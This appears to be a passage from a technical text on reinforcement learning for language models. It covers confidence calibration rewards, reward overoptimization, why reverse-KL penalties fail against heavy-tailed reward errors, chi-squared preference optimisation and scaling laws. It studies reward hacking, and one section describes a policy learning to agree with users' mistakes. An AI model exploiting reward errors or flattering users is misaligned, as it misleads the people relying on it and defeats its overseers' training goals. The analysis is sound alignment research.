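Plain RL improved calibration on HotpotQA but made it worse on the other tasks. In both settings its ECE equals its error rate, as it would if the model claimed to be almost certain every time. If so, the improvement on HotpotQA came entirely from higher accuracy. The tilted-target calculation doesn't explain the model's stated confidence, because it concerns the probabilities of answers and the RL reward never depended on stated confidence.

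Prompting accounts for little of RLCR's gain. Asking the plain RL model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA to 0.34, while RLCR without this analysis still reached 0.09. In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for plain RL. Adding a short supervised stage before RLCR lowered the ECE to 0.08, but accuracy on unrelated tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because of forgetting.

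All of these runs used on-policy sampling and no KL penalty, so changing the reward was enough to change calibration. However, RLCR calibrates only the confidence that the model states. Its expected reward is highest when the model always gives the first answer and reports 70% confidence, so that answer would still appear in 100% of samples.

Even a suitable reward can fail to teach calibration if the samples don't vary enough. *CALIBER* (2026) also asks the model to state its confidence before reasoning, and scores that confidence against a target shared by all responses to the prompt. If the stated confidence is nearly the same in every response, the rewards are too, and the training signal is weak. The estimates can then collapse to a few values early in training and never recover.

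## Whether a reverse-KL penalty prevents reward overoptimization

Reward overoptimization happens when training keeps raising the reward while the quality that the reward stands for falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. RLHF developers use the reverse-KL penalty largely to prevent it. They expect a reward model to be most accurate on responses like those in its training data, which usually come from the reference policy or a similar policy. But the penalty can fail even if training perfectly fits its target, the reward-tilted policy, because the reward's errors tilt that policy too.

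### The curves

Measuring the effect with human judges would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. Its choices between pairs of responses served as training data for smaller proxy reward models, and the researchers then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of KL(π ‖ π₀), the gold score followed

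- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- RL: d(a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, for example, the RL curve peaks at 1.79 when the KL is about 20, and has dropped to 0.79 by a KL of 100. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method says little about the other.

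Most of the RL runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, with much the same effect as early stopping. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. The result agrees with the idealised update rule described earlier, under which an unpenalised run passes through the same tilted policies that a penalty defines.

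DPO's derivation includes a reverse-KL penalty, but DPO still overoptimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimization in three preference methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Gao's RL formula fitted the results well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but did not eliminate overoptimization.

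### How a small KL can hide a large error

Suppose a reward model has a flaw that gives some responses a reward above 10⁶, and the reference policy produces such responses with probability 10⁻¹². Other rewards average about zero. A policy that moves 0.001 of its probability onto the flawed responses, and otherwise matches the reference, raises its expected reward by at least about 1,000. The table shows how large three different penalties would be for this policy. The last column gives the probability that the optimal policy under each penalty produces a flawed response, if flawed responses earn exactly 10⁶ and all others earn 0.

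| Penalty | Divergence from the reference | Cost at β = 0.1 | Flawed responses at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.020 | 0.002 | Over 99.99% |
| Forward KL | 0.001 | 0.0001 | Over 99.99% |
| Chi-squared | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.0005% |

The reverse KL is small because it multiplies the probability moved, 0.001, by the logarithm of a billionfold increase, which is only 20.7. To cancel the gain in reward, β would have to be about 50,000. Forward KL restrains the policy even less, so switching to it would not help.

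Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen at any scale if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. A reward is heavy-tailed if, for every positive a, the probability of a reward above t is eventually larger than e^(−at). Their proof moves a probability of c/t onto responses with rewards above t. The expected reward then rises by about c or more, while the reverse KL is at most about

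(c/t) log [1 / P(reward > t)].

For large *t*, the logarithm is less than *at*, so the whole expression is less than *ac*. Since *a* can be arbitrarily small, the KL shrinks to zero while the gain in reward does not.

The example above fits a reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t², where t is 10⁶ and c is 1,000. If t were 10¹², the policy would need to move only a billionth of its probability for the same gain, and the KL would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference, so if the extreme rewards are errors, it is no better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

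The reverse-KL penalty is effective when the reward distribution has a light tail. For example, if the probability of a reward above t were e^(−t), moving 0.001 of the probability onto rewards above 10⁶ would produce a KL divergence of about 1,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality at the penalised optimum grows without limit as the penalty weight β falls.

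If the reward is true quality v plus an error x, the reward-tilted policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(v/β) exp(x/β). If v and x are independent under the reference policy, the second factor adds to the KL divergence from the reference policy without changing the distribution of v. For example, if v and x are both normally distributed with variance 1, a policy with a KL of K gains √K in average quality, compared with √(2K) for an error-free reward, so quality rises more slowly with K but never falls.

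Quality did fall in Gao's experiments, so the reward model's error was either heavy-tailed or dependent on quality. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards looked roughly normal on 16,000 responses written by a Llama 7B chat model. On random strings of tokens, Pythia's rewards also looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards. A policy that gave the highest-reward string from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, but its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher than Llama's. More thorough searches might still find larger errors.

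They therefore suspect that reward error and quality are dependent, and that the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. An error can do harm even if it averages zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the reward has an error of variance 4 only when quality is between −1 and 1. The highest rewards then go almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors. As the reward threshold rises, the average quality of responses above it approaches 1 (they incorrectly give the limit as 0), whereas with an error-free reward it would grow without limit.

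The theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL exist, but training may not find them. In the first example, a run with a billion samples from the reference policy would have only a 0.1% chance of including a flawed response. On-policy sampling could therefore protect a model where the penalty does not, although a series of smaller errors might lead the policy to the large one. Bounding the reward is a more dependable safeguard. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, raising the expected reward by 0.1 requires a reverse KL of at least 0.02. A bound prevents the catastrophic case but not ordinary overoptimization.

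### Chi-squared preference optimisation

The chi-squared penalty did better in the table because it squares the probability ratio instead of taking its logarithm. It also limits how far an average can shift. If a quantity has standard deviation s under the reference policy, its average under another policy can differ from its average under the reference by at most s√χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. For example, if a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and χ² is 4, optimisation can shift the average error by at most 0.2. This bound requires a finite standard deviation. If the probability of an error above t were 1/t^1.5, the standard deviation would be infinite, and Kwa's construction would work against a chi-squared penalty too.

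Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn this idea into a small change to DPO. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), has the following loss for a preferred response w and a rejected response l:

−log σ(clip[β φ(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β φ(π(l)/π₀(l))]), where φ(t) = t + log t.

DPO uses log t instead of φ(t) and does not clip. The clipping in χPO keeps the difference in implied reward between −2R and 2R, where the true rewards lie between 0 and R. The extra term t in φ(t) comes from adding half the chi-squared divergence to the reverse-KL penalty, which must still be included for the reason given in the derivation of f-DPO. At the optimum, χPO can make a response at most roughly 1 + R/β times as probable as it is under the reference, while the limit for DPO is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and 22,026.

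The guarantee for χPO depends on how well the reference policy's samples cover a comparison policy π*, as measured by

C(π*) = Σ π*(y) [π*(y)/π₀(y)] = 1 + χ².

C(π*) is 2 if π* always gives a response that the reference gives half the time, and 2,000 if the reference gives that response once in 2,000 samples. With a suitable β and n comparisons, χPO's true reward is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(C(π*)/n) below that of π*. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. DPO's guarantee requires the global coverage described earlier, even when π* is well covered.

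The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the model family contains the optimum of the penalised objective. The second assumption rules out misspecification, so χPO's theoretical advantage comes from its different target rather than from a better approximation to that target.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between DPO and χPO with four responses. Suppose the reference gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses once in 2,000 samples, and a poor response the rest of the time. The safe response earns 0.5, the first rare response 1, and the others 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. A reward function that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses then fits the data as well as the true one. If the learner picks the swapped function, DPO with β = 0.05 gives the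 second rare response, which earns 0, 96% of the time, while χPO with the same β gives the safe response 99% of the time. With β = 0.15, DPO gives the safe response 94% of the time, but Huang and colleagues prove that in a more elaborate case no β makes DPO competitive.

They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. The table gives win rates averaged over three random seeds.

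| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At each method's best setting in the table, the difference is within the noise. χPO tolerates a badly chosen β or too many epochs much better, although it also got worse after four epochs at β = 0.05. Part of this tolerance comes from χPO restraining the model more at the same β, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL.

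### Rewards that correlate with quality

Chi-squared penalties can also help outside preference learning. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes when cars drive as people normally do, but not when RL maximises speed.

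They prove that the proxy gain minus a chi-squared term gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. To see why, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy and let ρ be their correlation. The true reward is then ρ times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), so optimisation can lower its average by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and therefore

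true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²).

If the proxy gain is 0.9 and the χ² divergence is 1, a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and true rewards guarantees a true gain of at least 0.12. With a correlation of 0.5, the lower bound is −0.42, so the policy could be worse than the one it started from.

The divergence in this result compares occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. RLHF normally penalises differences in the choice of actions, and this penalty can be small even when a small change in action leads to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the occupancy divergence with a discriminator and tested it on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. Penalising occupancy gave a higher true reward than penalising actions in all of them. Chi-squared was usually less sensitive than KL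 to the strength of the penalty, and often reached a higher true reward. The evidence for penalising occupancy instead of actions is more consistent than the evidence for replacing KL with chi-squared.

### Penalties towards an imitator

A reference policy is usually only an imitation of the people whose behaviour developers trust. If those people would never take a certain action, a policy that takes it has an infinite reverse KL from them. But limited training data can't rule the action out, so the imitator might give it a probability of one in a million. A policy that always takes the action then has a reverse KL of only 13.8 nats from the imitator. The DPO models in Song and colleagues' summarisation tests had moved much further than that from their reference.

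*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses this problem for a Bayesian imitator, which averages over many possible explanations of the demonstrations. An optimiser can exploit strange possibilities that the imitator has not confidently ruled out. The paper instead proposes a pessimistic imitator as the reference. This imitator gives an action substantial probability only if the action has substantial probability under every explanation it still considers plausible. If this imitator is cautious enough, a KL penalty towards it restrains the policy at least as strongly as a penalty towards the trusted people's own behaviour would.

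The pessimistic imitator's probabilities can add up to less than one, in which case the policy must be allowed to decline to act. Each time it declines, a person may have to take over, which could be a serious drawback, according to the paper. Like χPO, this approach becomes more cautious where data is scarce, but it does so by changing the reference policy while keeping the KL penalty.

### How much KL the comparisons can support

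Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation grows with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

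s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit on K holds even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The limit on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), there is no information to guide further optimisation. The KL budget should therefore grow by only about 0.7 for each doubling of M.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the comparisons were noisy. The results therefore give stronger evidence that this peak reward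 grows slowly with the budget M than that it follows the square root of log M.

The experiment selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt, all sampled from the reference policy, without training any new policies. Best-of-n on such a pool reaches a KL of only about 8. An error on responses that the reference policy generates once in a trillion samples would not have shown up. The experiment supports the rule for moderate optimisation, where the effectiveness of the KL penalty was least in doubt.

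### The case for the KL penalty

The reverse-KL penalty is easy to compute, since it needs only the two models' log-probabilities for responses the policy has already written. Gao's gold scores were still rising at moderate KL, and a penalty is one convenient way to keep a run in that range. Small reward errors also do little harm there. Wu and colleagues' analysis of f-divergence penalties implies that if the learned reward never underestimates the true one, the optimal policy's shortfall in penalised reward under reverse KL is at most 1/β times the mean squared error on its own responses. With errors of 0.01 and β = 0.1, the bound is 0.001. Wu and colleagues nevertheless consider KL too weak when sparse data forces the reward model to extrapolate, because the errors on the policy's own responses may then be large.

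Stronger penalties also suppress useful changes. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy solves it 96% of the time under a reverse-KL penalty, but only 0.6% of the time under a chi-squared penalty. Lowering β to about 0.0005 would raise the chi-squared figure to 96%, but it would equally amplify a response that was just as rare and earned the same reward by mistake. Developers who train reasoning models want such large increases, and many of their recipes use no penalty.

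### What no penalty can repair

A divergence penalty depends only on the probabilities the two policies assign, so it can't distinguish a rare correct proof from a rare response that fools the reward model if both have the same reference probability and reward. It also can't correct the reward model's errors on common responses. If the reference policy is equally likely to correct a user's mistake or agree with it, and the reward model scores agreement slightly higher, the reverse-KL optimum agrees more than half the time at every finite β. If the reference policy already preferred to agree, a strong penalty would preserve that preference.

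There are also gaps in the data that no offline algorithm can make up for. Huang and colleagues prove that when people's preferences don't follow a single reward function, good coverage of the best policy is not enough to learn it from a fixed set of comparisons, whatever penalty the algorithm uses. Online methods can collect new comparisons on the responses the policy has begun to favour and correct the reward model there. Wu and colleagues' first online algorithm adds a bonus to uncertain rewards, whereas χPO treats them cautiously. The bonus is useful because trying an overrated response produces a comparison that shows it is overrated. This works only if the judges can recognise the error, and each round of new judgements costs money.
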